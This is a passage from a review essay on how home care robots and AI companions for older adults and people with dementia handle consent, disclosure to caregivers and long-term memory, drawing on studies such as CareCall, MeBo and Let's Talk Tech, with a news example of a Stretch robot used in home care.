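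Blurring a parent's face or showing only an outline did not appeal to most participants. They would know who it was anyway, and one said blurring would make the parent feel more distant. Blurring can hide nakedness from a stranger who checks an alarm, but a son would still see that his mother has a visitor. One participant suggested monitoring only high-risk places such as the bathtub, and leaving out whether the television was on or the doors were open.

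Professionals can also find a live view excessive. A physiotherapist in the Parkinson's study did not want to check whether a patient was sitting on the couch or doing exercises in the evening, calling it "a bridge too far". Caregivers in *Requirements for Unobtrusive Monitoring to Support Home-Based Dementia Care* did not much mind a system recording them during visits, but wanted to be able to switch it off at any time. They were generally willing to accept some loss of the patient's privacy for safety and quality of life. Monitoring is easier to accept when people can switch it off, and the person receiving care should also be able to do so where possible.

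These interviews suggest that most caregivers could manage with an immediate alert when something is seriously wrong and a short daily message otherwise. Neither requires a camera that relatives can open whenever they like. After an alert, a caregiver may want to see whether the patient has really fallen. The robot could open its camera for that one event and keep a record of who looked.

### Asking before each disclosure

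Some older people want a say in every disclosure. For *Voice Assistants for Mental Health Services*, Wong, Jeong and colleagues (2024) asked six older adults and seven family caregivers to write conversations for an imaginary voice assistant that would help people with depression plan enjoyable activities and track how they felt. The older adults were largely confined to their homes and had experienced symptoms of depression. The caregivers supported other people, not these older adults.

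The older adults generally thought it useful to share their moods and activities with caregivers, but they wanted the assistant to ask each time rather than once at the start. Their preferences might change from day to day, and some activities were "potentially embarrassing". They might also leave something out because it was too trivial to interest anyone. When choosing between dialogues, they all preferred a question such as "Would you like to share [data] with your supporter?" to an announcement that the assistant was sharing the data. The caregivers thought more about what the assistant would collect and how securely a company would store it.

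Six people are too few to show how common this wish is, and moods are more sensitive than many things a robot reports. But their reasons make sense for a robot too. A woman who agrees in January to share her daily activities cannot know what she will be doing in June, or with whom.

Asking for consent to each disclosure can mean too many questions. If a robot asks each day about tablets, sleep, mood and walking, and asks separately about telling a nurse, a daughter and a son, it asks twelve questions a day. In most of the scenarios, the people in Wong's study preferred short, direct language from the assistant, and someone with depression may have little energy for daily requests. People who are tired of questions may start saying yes without listening, and their recorded consent would then mean very little. The caregivers in Alkhatib's study similarly accepted terms they had not read.

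A daily message could reduce this burden. Each evening, the robot could show the woman what it proposed to send her daughter and let her remove anything she didn't want to share. She would answer one question instead of several and see what her daughter was going to read. The robot would not ask again about routine information she had already decided on, such as telling the nurse about a missed dose. It would ask separately only when it had something new to report, or someone new to report it to. If she lived with her husband, it would also have to ask when he couldn't hear, since the people in Wong's study worried about the assistant announcing private information in front of others.

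This arrangement would still give her control, without which many people would not accept monitoring. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 825 Americans about location tracking, audio recording to detect changes in brain health, and a telepresence robot. People were fairly comfortable sending information to their main supporter, but their comfort depended on having control. Most rated each of five control options very or extremely important.

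Someone who is unconscious on the bathroom floor cannot approve a message, so the household has to agree beforehand which events trigger an emergency call and who receives it, as with Louis's falls. The household also has to decide what the robot should do when it gets no reply. The robot should send nothing if the woman ignores a question about telling her daughter how she slept, but it should call for help if she has just fallen and does not answer when it asks whether she is all right.

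## What people want before and after memory loss begins

A robot can ask someone each evening what it may tell her daughter, but only while she can understand the question. Memory loss makes such decisions harder just as a person starts to need more help. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, spoke to older adults with and without memory problems about software agents that might support them at home. Many of the healthy participants did not want an agent yet, but they expected it to know them well if their memory ever failed, which would probably require it to start recording before they needed it.

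### Pat's driving and Felix's front door

The study, led from Carnegie Mellon University, involved 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, and nine pairs, each a person with memory problems and a relative who looked after them. Most came from senior centres in poorer neighbourhoods. The caregivers ranged from a 20-year-old son to an 80-year-old wife.

The researchers used a method called speed dating, in which people react to several imagined futures in quick succession. In each one-hour session, a researcher showed a storyboard (a short comic strip), read its text aloud and asked whether the problem in it was worth solving. The researcher then asked about the agent's behaviour before showing the next storyboard. Healthy participants discussed about six storyboards on average, and the pairs discussed three or four. Both groups saw the same stories, but the characters were healthy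 in one set and had memory problems in the other. The storyboards called the agent a "bot" because people with memory problems had reacted badly to the words "AI" and "agent" in pilot sessions.

In one storyboard, Pat lives alone and has memory problems. Last week she stopped at a green light while her son was in the car. Today he is going with her to a doctor's appointment, and he suggests that he drive from now on. Pat says it happened only once. The bot then mentions that she also veered onto the shoulder last week and almost missed a stop sign.

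In another scenario, Felix has wandered off several times and is at home alone while his wife, Veronica, buys groceries. When he walks to the front door, the bot locks it and messages Veronica that he tried to leave. Other bots tell a daughter that her parent has not bathed for days, or tell a relative that someone has overspent.

Participants with memory problems gave reasons for and against a bot telling their families how they were doing. A 71-year-old woman feared that it could "rat you out" if her children asked how she had been driving. A 69-year-old man said his children would need to know if he often made mistakes with money. One healthy man thought the bot was right to report overspending to a spouse, while another healthy participant wanted it to stay out of people's finances altogether. Caregivers wanted to decide who else heard about a relative's decline. One man, who remembered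 how hard it had been for his father to lose control of his money, would not have wanted a bot to tell anyone but him.

The two groups were less distinct than they sound because participants chose their own group. On a questionnaire, seven of the 16 "healthy" participants and five of the nine caregivers reported memory problems. Only one person had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, a decline greater than that of normal ageing but less severe than dementia. The differences between the groups may therefore reflect how people saw themselves as much as how well they remembered things.

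### Recording before anyone needs it

Many healthy participants worried that using an agent meant for people with memory loss would make them more likely to develop it, just as getting a fall detector might make them more likely to fall. Others felt they would be giving up control. A 74-year-old woman did not want help with her finances because she liked to check her bank account almost every day.

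But when they imagined needing help, they pictured an agent that had been with them for years. The man who approved of reporting the overspending pointed out that the bot and the couple had been "together that long". Participants with memory problems and their caregivers were willing to use an agent now, and would have liked to start earlier. One husband thought people should start no later than the early stage of noticeable memory difficulties. His wife, who had memory problems, thought it would be wise to start before any decline.

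Chang and colleagues suggest a "pre-positioned" agent, which would learn in the background while its user was healthy and act only when the user needed it. Families might first adopt it for ordinary chores, perhaps when their children start school, so that it would already be familiar when someone's memory began to fail. But if a couple adopted the agent at 35 and one of them developed dementia at 75, it could hold forty years of records, including records of their children growing up, made without the children's consent.

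Healthy participants also preferred an agent that stayed out of sight, which Chang and colleagues call "unremarkable". Such an agent is easier to live with but also easier to forget, as some people forgot the sensors in their homes. The researchers acknowledge that collecting so much data may create a new privacy problem. None of the situations they list involves asking participants in advance about years of recording, so participants' expectation that an agent would know them well is not permission to record them for that long.

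### Learning about someone without recording everything

The simplest alternative is to ask people about themselves. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) placed a therapy robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. Participants told the researchers beforehand about their jobs, travels and hobbies, and the researchers used these details in the exercises, for example by including places a person had visited. Pat could tell a robot which music calms her, and her son could add what she leaves out. They may not know how often she gets up at night, but a few weeks of readings would probably be enough to find out.

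A robot could also record selected facts and let its owner check them. In *REMORA*, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) describe a phone and web assistant for people with memory loss. It records speech with people's consent and turns it into short entries, such as appointments, instructions and where someone put a document. It shows when it is recording, and users can read, correct and delete the entries. Each answer includes the source conversation and its time, and the assistant is designed not to answer if no entry supports an answer.

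Deleting memories was difficult because an early version of the assistant spread each one across three databases, and the assistant could still retrieve a memory if deletion failed in one of them. The developers therefore moved everything into a single database. Even so, their survey and a pilot study with people who had memory loss suggested that privacy, more than accuracy, limited people's willingness to use the assistant.

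If someone does want a long record, a robot could keep it locked in the home until conditions set by that person were met. Pat might require her doctor and a relative of her choice to agree that she needed the help. The robot could then use the record for particular purposes, such as keeping to her usual bedtime, without showing anyone all of it. If she died without needing it, the robot would erase it. This idea is an inference from what people in the storyboard study hoped for and feared. Chang and colleagues neither proposed nor tested it.

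Parts of it are feasible. Akinrintoyo and Salomons collected no video and stored all their data in participants' homes. But their trial lasted a week, and technical failures such as power cuts and unstable internet connections caused eight missed sessions. Keeping a record safe and readable for decades would be much harder.

People would also argue about the conditions for opening the lock. Pat's son would most want to see her driving record when she denied having a problem. The lock might never open if it needed her agreement, but it would give her little protection if he could open it alone. A lock also wouldn't help people who fear that having the agent will bring on dementia. Asking questions at the first signs of trouble avoids most of these difficulties. The robot would have less information about the person, but people at that stage seem more willing to have one.

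### An agent that speaks for the person later

Some participants with memory problems hoped an agent would speak up for them when they no longer could. A 70-year-old woman imagined it giving information to her financial adviser, lawyer and doctors once she was "not there mentally anymore". She wanted her legal papers to give the agent a role, as a will records someone's wishes while they can still express them. Chang and colleagues attribute this wish to the group, but she gave both quotations from people with memory problems that directly support it, so it is hard to tell how many others shared it.

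A healthy 73-year-old woman described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was afraid to object in case her son stopped loving her. The participant thought an agent could object on her friend's behalf, because the family could not accuse it of wanting something for itself.

That confidence may be misplaced, since an agent can favour whoever set it up or pays for it. Speaking for someone also means disclosing things about them. If the friend's agent told her son that she resented the new will, it would reveal something she had kept from him to protect their relationship.

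Caregivers mostly wanted to make the final decision because they felt responsible for what happened. One husband, however, thought a good enough agent should take part in decisions. Chang and colleagues leave open how an agent could advise a caregiver and represent the older person at the same time. Relatives may also disagree. If a daughter wants her mother to move to a care home and a son wants her to stay where she is, each could ask the same agent for support.

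The person's own wishes may change too. A woman who refused every camera at 65 might enjoy seeing her daughter on a robot's screen at 80, and someone who once agreed to share everything might become frightened of being watched. Chang and colleagues suggest that an agent could infer what someone would probably have wanted from their past decisions, but this approach could miss such changes.

Medical ethicists have debated a similar idea for patients who can no longer choose their treatment. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) proposes a language model that would predict a patient's choice after further training on that person's emails, posts and other digital traces. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) objects that if those traces contain a relevant statement, the family should read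 the statement itself. If they contain none, the model will still produce a plausible guess in the patient's style, which the family may mistake for evidence of what the patient wanted.

Marchegiani would instead have software find the patient's own statements and show them word for word, with their date, source and context. The software would sort them into those for and against a treatment, and relatives and clinicians would interpret them. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends prediction by pointing out that relatives are often wrong about what patients want and find the responsibility very stressful. Even an imperfect prediction could therefore help. Marchegiani discusses an experiment in which AI agents with access to interview transcripts still inferred people's preferences incorrectly 16% of the time.

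For a home robot, showing a person's past statements with their dates seems safer than speaking in the person's voice. Relatives could see that Pat refused cameras fifteen years ago and ask whether the refusal still applied. They would still depend on the robot to find the relevant statements, and they could give too much weight to an old remark made in anger.

### When to alert a caregiver and when to say nothing

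Someone with dementia may lose track of the time, where they are or who other people are. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* reports interviews about how a robot might respond. The interviewees were four family caregivers, three professional caregivers and seven other practitioners, such as dementia nurses, but no one with dementia. Eleven of the 14 said that confusion about time was the most common form of disorientation, and eight said that disorientation was a particular problem at night.

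Ten interviewees wanted the robot to involve a caregiver, mainly when there was a safety risk or the robot was unsure what was happening. Six clearly preferred to be told directly and promptly when someone needed to step in, and one family caregiver preferred a phone call because the matter might be urgent. When the robot should involve a caregiver depended on how confused the person was and on the time of day. Interviewees also warned that a robot that made more work for caregivers might not stay in use for long. Caregivers in the storyboard study also worried about constant alerts, but they were afraid of missing something important too.

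Caregivers often neither raise an alarm nor correct the person. One professional caregiver said people sometimes get angry when corrected "because that's not their reality". A family caregiver said that telling a relative the time used to help but no longer did. Another professional said staff sometimes tell the truth and sometimes don't, to reduce stress. The researchers conclude that a robot should sometimes reassure or distract the person, or do nothing. A robot might also be able to say some things more easily than a caregiver can. One interviewee thought people accept corrections more easily from a computer, because caregivers irritate them with constant corrections.

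A robot may keep a record of a person's memory lapses even if it never mentions them. To detect that she is waiting for lunch at four in the morning or repeating a question, it needs stored information about her routine and what she said earlier. Over several months, a list of such episodes would amount to a history of her decline. Relatives could use it to arrange more help at night, or to argue that she was not fit to change her will. The household therefore has to decide separately whether the robot should correct her, whether it should alert someone and whether it should keep a note. For many harmless episodes, the robot could do none of these.

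The interviewees expected people with dementia to differ in how they felt about a robot that listens to them. "It depends on the person," one nurse said. The researchers recommend that both users and caregivers control the robot's sensing and privacy settings, but do not say whose choice should count if the two disagree.

*Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders* (Green, Dao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 11 people with dementia, along with 90 informal caregivers, 11 formal caregivers and four care providers. All the groups accepted a robot storing data to personalise what it did. People with dementia and informal caregivers stressed consent but supported collecting data for safety, while the professionals emphasised privacy more. One person with dementia wanted sound and video recordings that could reveal abuse. The participants with dementia were able to complete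 an online survey, so their answers are weak evidence of what people want in later stages of the disease.

### Which controls people want

Berridge and colleagues surveyed 825 Americans about control over care technology, including 201 who reported memory problems or had seen a doctor about them. They asked everyone how important five options would be.

| Option | Rated very or extremely important |
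|---|---|
| Pausing a technology at home when you want privacy | 94% |
| Controlling when a remotely driven video-chat robot is on | 88% |
| Trying out a technology before deciding to keep it | 84% |
| Occasional reminders of what information it collects | 76% |
| Your main supporter checking now and then whether you have changed your mind | 67% |

People with and without memory problems did not differ significantly in how comfortable they were with the technologies or in how much they wanted these controls. The survey found no evidence that people stop caring about control once their memory starts to fail. This does not prove that the two groups want the same things, because the survey relied on people's own reports of their memory and the sample was 96% white and unusually well educated.

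The most popular option is hard to use for someone who forgets that the robot is recording or where the pause button is. Companies worry that someone with dementia will pause a device and forget to turn it back on. A timed pause like the "snooze" that Schulz and colleagues proposed could prevent this. Berridge and colleagues suggest that the device also signal when it is restarting and show the person exactly what the caregiver receives.

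Check-ins came last in the survey, perhaps because healthy people expect to speak up if they change their minds. They probably matter more for someone who no longer remembers agreeing. Berridge and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people without cognitive impairment became less comfortable with video monitoring over a year, while those with mild impairment did not become less willing. The people with mild impairment may have valued the extra safety or been less aware of the risks.

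### Renewing consent as capacity changes

Capacity, the ability to understand a decision and make it, does not disappear with a dementia diagnosis. *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia* makes this point in describing a trial in Italy, the Netherlands and Taiwan, where researchers gave the wishes of people with dementia priority over their families' and monitored consent throughout. Capacity can also vary. In *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App*, which concerns alerts about missing people with dementia, a service provider said that capacity is "not an on/off button". The same person might be happy to share information one day and object the next.

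Forgetting why they are being monitored can make people anxious about being watched and lead them to disable or destroy the equipment, according to a study quoted in *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*. People can take off a wristband, but *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* notes that sensors in a room can monitor someone who never touches them, which makes recording without consent more likely. The review recommends treating consent as a continuing process.

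People can start by writing down their wishes early. In *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2022) tested a web tool called Let's Talk Tech with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's disease and their care partners, nearly all of them spouses. Each pair discussed the benefits and risks of location tracking, home sensors, web cameras and companion robots. The tool then recorded which technologies the person with Alzheimer's would accept, and on what conditions, in a summary the pair could edit later.

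In *LET'S TALK TECH* (2024), Berridge reports that all 29 pairs of people with Alzheimer's and their care partners completed the conversation tool. About half found parts of the conversation uncomfortable, but all said it was worth it. Care partners knew more about the other person's preferences afterwards, although the pilot had no comparison group. People in 12 pairs wanted more scenarios to help them imagine the future, and some were unsure what a companion robot could do. A few days after using the tool, four or five of the 29 people with Alzheimer's could not remember it well enough to answer most questions about it. A person may therefore make a considered choice and soon forget making it.

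The summary also contains private information. *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a later study of 15 pairs and 32 clinicians, found that ten care partners wanted to share the summary with other relatives and 30 clinicians wanted to receive it. The person with memory loss would still need to agree to the sharing.

A household could combine the written summary with regular check-ins, although none of these studies tested this with a home robot. Suppose Pat agreed last year that the robot could tell her son how she slept. Once a month, someone other than her son could show her a recent message, remind her what the robot records and ask whether she still wants to share it. If she says no, the messages would stop until the next check-in, even if she cannot explain why. If she no longer understands the question but seems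 content, the summary could guide whoever gives proxy consent. If she seems distressed, that would be a reason to stop and reconsider.

It is harder to know what to do if Pat once refused to share something and now says yes. She may have changed her mind, or she may be agreeing to please whoever is asking. Agreeing to share requires more understanding than refusing, so before the robot sends anything, it seems reasonable to check that she knows who will receive the information.

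Decisions about Pat's driving cannot depend on her consent alone, because she could injure someone else. A 64-year-old wife in the storyboard study called the same problem "a catch-22" because alerts about her husband's driving would cause her stress, but she did not want him to hurt anyone. Pat and her son could decide early which mistakes the robot would report and who would then assess her driving. The robot would not need to give her son a record of everywhere she went.

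## Companions that remember past conversations

People who used MeBo and CareCall, two voice agents that remember earlier conversations, mostly liked being remembered. MeBo is an American prototype that runs in a web browser, and CareCall is a South Korean service that phones people at home to check on them. Neither has a robot body, so they store only what people tell them or upload, whereas a home robot with cameras could store much more. Even with this limited memory, some CareCall users became frustrated when it accurately remembered an illness and asked about it again.

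### From a memory box to a companion

In *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026) designed MeBo with 11 Americans aged 63 to 78 and tested it with 20 aged 66 to 78. In the design stage, each person spent 90 minutes on a video call discussing storyboards about a "Memory Box", a device that would prompt people to reminisce and store their stories. They also sorted cards showing types of memory and personality traits, and listed what they wished the box could do.

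The participants cared about how the device would behave in conversation as well as what it would store. One said it would be "like having a little friend sitting there". Most wanted it to listen more than it spoke. They expected it to recall earlier conversations, but also wanted control over what it sensed, who could see the results and when it engaged with them. One said, "I wouldn't want the device to engage me."

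Another participant would accept such a device only if it was not connected to an online AI. The version the researchers tested would not have met that condition, because it used Google's Gemini model for conversation and copied its database to a cloud backup.

### What MeBo stores and how people correct it

After each reply, MeBo extracts facts, worries, plans and some of the user's exact words from the conversation. It compares them with what it has already stored to find duplicates and possible corrections, and sorts its memories into ten "life chapters". If the user agrees, it also writes a journal that summarises each topic.

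MeBo starts each new session with whatever the last one left unfinished. It also puts unresolved health worries and planned follow-ups ahead of memories that only resemble the current topic. If someone mentions childhood summers at the beach, MeBo may ask about last week's sore knee before it returns to an older story about the sea.

A dashboard shows users what MeBo has stored, with their own statements labeled "You said this" and the program's inferences labeled "MeBo noticed". Users can correct a memory by telling MeBo it is wrong, or edit or delete it on the dashboard, and this changes what MeBo says later. But MeBo can't explain why it gave a particular reply, so someone puzzled by a remark would have to search the dashboard for the entry behind it.

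Users can let relatives or friends view or edit their memories, and can withdraw this access at any time. A relative with edit access can add photographs and correct details, which changes what MeBo later recalls. If a daughter adds an entry, neither label would show that it came from her, and she may remember a family quarrel differently from her mother. Rahman and colleagues suggest that future systems may need to record who contributed what and keep different accounts of the same event.

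### What people kept from their families

Each of the 20 participants used MeBo for one session that simulated a year. They played Alex Mitchell, a fictional 65-year-old whose story was on eight cards. The researchers had filled the account with invented memories, such as a photograph of Alex's garden, but participants also added memories of their own.

Participants gave MeBo an average usability score of 87.75 out of 100. Nearly all valued how it helped them recall and organise their memories, and most valued being able to change what it stored and decide who could see it. One participant trusted it "significantly more" because they could delete anything. Participants also felt more positive after the session, but the study had no comparison group, so an hour of reminiscing with a person might have helped just as much. They were divided on whether they would use MeBo. Seven gave the highest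 rating, and seven gave a rating at or below the midpoint.

Some participants liked the idea of passing stories on to their families, but a few set limits. One declined to involve their daughters, saying, "There are parts of my life that my daughters aren't aware of."

Some people felt differently about what they would share after their death. One woman did not want her family involved while she was alive, but thought that sharing material after her death was "a wonderful idea" because it would preserve her thoughts. Another participant said you would want your family to see some things but not others. A man who wanted to leave his daughter an account of his life called the record of his conversations "the rough draft of me", and would rather polish it first. These remarks suggest that relatives should inherit only what the person has selected for them. Selection matters even more for a robot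 that also records what it sees and overhears, because its owner may never have meant to share those things with anyone.

The memories may also disappear while their owner is still alive. Rahman and colleagues point to Soulmate, an AI companion service whose users lost both the companion and their shared history when the service closed. They propose storing memories separately from any one model or company so that people can export them.

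The test is stronger evidence that people like these controls than that they would use them for years. Much of the stored history was Alex's, so participants didn't learn how it feels to have a machine repeat something they told it months earlier.

### What CareCall's memory did to disclosure

CareCall is a deployed system in which a language model phones socially isolated people, mostly on low incomes, for a two- or three-minute chat each week. Public officials monitor the recordings and contact anyone who seems unwell or keeps missing calls.

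The first version kept no information between calls. In September 2022, its developers added a memory for five topics: health, meals, sleep, pets and places the person visits. After each call, a language model summarises what the person said about these topics, and the system uses the summary in later calls. It also removes outdated entries, such as a note about regular clinic visits for leg pain once the treatment has ended.

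*Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared 576 calls made to 66 people whose version of the service had memory with 676 calls made to 81 people whose version did not, all during each person's first ten weeks with the service. The table shows how often the researchers noted each kind of remark, as a percentage of the number of calls.

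| Remark | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Details of a health problem | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| Details of medical care | 31.8% | 13.5% |
| Details about meals | 17.5% | 4.3% |
| Details about physical activity | 11.6% | 22.3% |
| Appreciation of the chatbot | 87.7% | 49.9% |

One man told CareCall in his first call that he had insomnia. When it asked about this two calls later, he explained that he had taken sleeping pills for over 30 years because of trauma from an injury. Several of the nine users interviewed said such questions felt caring. An 81-year-old woman said, "Even your family can't remember everything, can they?"

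Memory probably accounts for only part of the difference between the groups. The researchers compared different municipalities rather than assigning people at random. They also left out 27 people whose version had a memory but never used it in a question during the ten weeks. These people may have said little worth remembering, and the researchers had no equivalent way to remove quiet people from the other group. The developers had also trained the newer version on extra sample conversations that gave priority to health and meals. That priority, combined with the limited length of calls, may be why people said less about exercise.

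Within the memory group, people gave more detail after hearing more questions based on earlier calls. This fits the idea that being remembered encourages people to talk, though talkative people also give a system more to remember.

What people tell CareCall can also reach the officials. One man complained in his fourth call that he was talking to an answering machine. He began to share more after CareCall asked about his back pain in the sixth call, and in the ninth he mentioned that he was taking psychiatric medication. Users had agreed to the collection of health information, and the service exists to find people who need help. But when the system remembers a health problem from an earlier call, users may more easily forget that an official might be listening. A home robot that reports to a nurse could have the same effect.

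### Asking again about an illness that won't improve

Questions about chronic illness frustrated some CareCall users by reminding them that they would not get better. One woman said in her second call that she did not expect her back pain to go away, but CareCall kept asking about it, and she kept giving much the same answer. Other people with lasting pain thanked CareCall for asking.

Forgetting a user's illness didn't help either. A woman using the version without memory had already mentioned her leg pain when CareCall asked whether she exercised regularly. She sighed and said she couldn't even walk. When it later asked whether she had any pain, she replied, "You need to stop that. I'm always in pain."

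A better system would remember the pain but ask about it less often. It could avoid suggesting a walk, and bring up the pain again when there was news, such as a new treatment. Asking less often might conflict with the purpose of the service, since Jo and colleagues point out that even an unchanged answer tells health workers how someone is doing. An official who needs weekly updates could perhaps get them from a general question about the week.

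The interviews also suggested that health questions based on earlier calls could raise privacy concerns, and the wording of those questions may matter. Jo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people found a chatbot more engaging when it quoted or paraphrased what they had said before, but worried more about privacy. When it referred to their earlier statements only indirectly, they doubted that it had understood them.

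### When a robot contradicts someone's memory

Older adults also seem to like being remembered by a physical robot. In *What Do Older Adults Want?* (2025), they were highly satisfied with a robot's ability to remember them across several sessions. The risk is that people may trust a robot's memory more than their own.

In *Who Should I Believe?*, 176 adults watched a film in which a healthcare robot says its user's medicine is due at four, but the user remembers five. Answering as if they were the user, 113 said they would take it at four, 53 chose five, one would not take it, and nine gave another answer.

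The researchers call this a tendency towards overtrust, because some people followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference. The term may be too strong for those who thought the user had forgotten, since the video did not establish which time was right. The participants, who were 41 on average, also had only a fictional person's word for the time, not a memory of their own. Someone who has taken a tablet at five for years might be harder to persuade. In another 2025 experiment, *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots*, people remained reluctant to trust a robot that corrected their mistaken beliefs.

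The healthcare robot either gave no explanation for the four o'clock time or showed that it came from a change made on an iPad through the family's shared account. Without an explanation, 44 of 88 people thought the most likely cause was the user's own mistake, and only four thought that someone else had changed the information. With the explanation, 19 of 88 blamed the user and 31 suspected someone else.

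People's explanations were closely related to their decisions. Of those who blamed the user, 87% followed the robot, compared with 34% of those who thought someone else had changed the record. But showing the source did not significantly change how many people followed the robot overall. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed it when it showed the source and 73% when it did not.

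A record therefore needs a source mainly so that people can find out what went wrong. Someone who learns that the change came from the shared iPad can ask her husband whether he meant to change his own reminder. She would still need to check the prescription, which can usually settle when to take her medicine, unlike a family story, which can have several versions. The robot could help by showing her a copy of the prescription.

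Designers also need to consider who can correct the robot's records. If anyone in the house can change the medicine time, a child could do it by accident or an abusive partner on purpose. If only a daughter can change it, her mother can't fix an obvious error. The robot could let the mother dispute an entry at once, mark it as disputed, and ask a pharmacist or nurse to confirm the time before changing the schedule. It should also keep the old entry so someone can undo a mistaken correction.

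An error may be harder to correct once a person remembers it as true. *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* describes two experiments, with 120 people in all, in which a social robot occasionally gave people wrong information before a memory test, to see whether they would later remember it as true. If people form such false memories at home, a woman might sincerely confirm a wrong time because the robot had repeated it every day, so her agreement would be weak evidence that the robot's record was right.

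### When a disability follows someone into other conversations

An assistant that remembers past conversations saves some disabled people a lot of work. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled Americans about assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Seven welcomed an assistant remembering their disability or other facts about their body. One blind participant said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see." Memory is particularly useful for people who type slowly, and Taheri and colleagues warn that weakening it to protect privacy would make life harder for them.

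Many participants told the assistant what they needed without naming a condition. One said they used a wheelchair because they wanted accessible places to go, but never gave their diagnosis. A home robot could often work the same way. It can pick things up from the floor for someone who can't bend down without storing the name of their disease.

The assistant also applied information where it didn't belong. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepared things in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. When the same participant asked for help choosing a restaurant with a friend, the assistant objected that the suggestion didn't fit their diet. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant recorded a client's details as the participant's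 own.

Assistants also failed to use what they had stored. When someone with muscular dystrophy said they felt unwell, the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk, even though it had the condition stored in its memory. The participant called it an idiot. The same person can therefore be reminded of their disability too often and also have it ignored.

Participants differed on how to control what an assistant remembers. Eight discussed a button on each message to tell the assistant whether to remember it, and four of them rejected the idea. One could not say in advance when a fact would become relevant, and another wouldn't notice what the assistant was saving. All five who discussed a visible record of stored information liked it. One participant already checked what each assistant had stored, found it "90% right" and corrected the rest. Another would let the assistant remember everything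 if nobody else had access to the account.

A companion's record of past conversations may surprise its user. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without the user asking, and about a third of the users had health information in theirs.

The study can't show how often these problems occur, because it relied on what 12 participants, most of them experienced with technology, had noticed. None of them discussed a robot at home, where a visitor might hear it make a misplaced remark about a disability.

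### A useful memory at the wrong moment

A system selects what to store before it has information about who will be present later, their mood or what they will want. It may recall a fact correctly and still use it badly. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) also distinguishes retaining a memory from giving support that suits the moment.

*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with eight users of AI companions, who were not patients. One user was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked, "are you okay?", because she had been feeling low two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink to cool down, and the companion reminded them not to have anything cold. The first companion responded to a mood that had passed, and the second put an old preference ahead of what the user now wanted. The interviewees were also disappointed when a companion ignored things they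 had deliberately told it, so saying nothing about the past was not a safe default.

Guo and colleagues turned these complaints into instructions for a language model. Before it uses a memory, the model must check whether the memory is still valid, whether the person has allowed this use, whether it would add anything, and whether there is a reason to use it now. It must also decide how much of the memory to use. The model can then ignore the memory, let it shape the reply without mentioning it, mention it, or ask first.

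Using a memory without mentioning it seems particularly useful for a home robot. If a woman with a painful leg has friends over for tea, the robot can bring her cup to her chair without explaining why. But the robot's actions can still reveal private information. If it suddenly starts offering her only decaffeinated drinks, her friends may guess that she has a heart problem.

The instructions have had only limited testing. Guo and colleagues tried them on five language models in 80 written situations, with two other models as judges. The judges preferred the replies that followed the instructions by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, but the improvement was not clear for the GPT and Claude models. The researchers do not claim that users would prefer these replies.

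A robot might also need to watch people more closely to judge when to bring something up. To avoid asking about someone's low mood while she is singing, it has to detect that she is singing and infer that she is happy. She could reduce this monitoring by giving the robot a simple rule, such as not mentioning her leg unless she does.

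## What robots now in homes record, keep and share

Robot makers publish more about what their products can do than about what happens to the information they collect. Intuition Robotics, which makes the companion robot ElliQ, keeps a former user's personal information for at least six years unless the user withdraws consent. The privacy policy of 1X, which makes the humanoid NEO, covers the company's website but does not mention NEO's cameras. American health-privacy law generally does not protect the information such a robot collects if the family bought it themselves, but European law protects health information regardless of who supplied the robot.

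### Robbie in New Hampshire

Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, live in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. They could not find enough paid help, so she wrote to Momotaz Begum, a professor at the nearby University of New Hampshire, to ask about robotic dogs. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the robot they got instead, which has wheels and a screen for a face. Some people have compared it to a coat rack, and the couple call it Robbie.

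Robbie is a Stretch 4, a model that Hello Robot sells for nearly $30,000. Begum's laboratory runs the trial with money from the National Institute on Aging. Several times a day the robot leaves its charger and finds Brian. It asks whether he wants to exercise and, if he says yes, plays a workout video on its screen. It also reminds him to eat, drink and take his medicine, and prompts him to wash after he goes into the bathroom.

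Brian said he had realised he couldn't remember to wash his face and armpits, and that the robot "kind of set me free almost". Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave him for long. Now she shops in person and can go out to play mahjong.

The robot needs a lot of information to do this. Robotics 24/7's *Hello Robot unveils Stretch 4 robot that can actively assist people* lists two 3D laser scanners, three high-resolution cameras and six laser line sensors. According to O'Brien, the robot combines its own readings with those of other sensors in the home to work out where it is and who is in the room. Some device must also detect that Brian has entered the bathroom, although a simple sensor at the door could do that without a camera inside.

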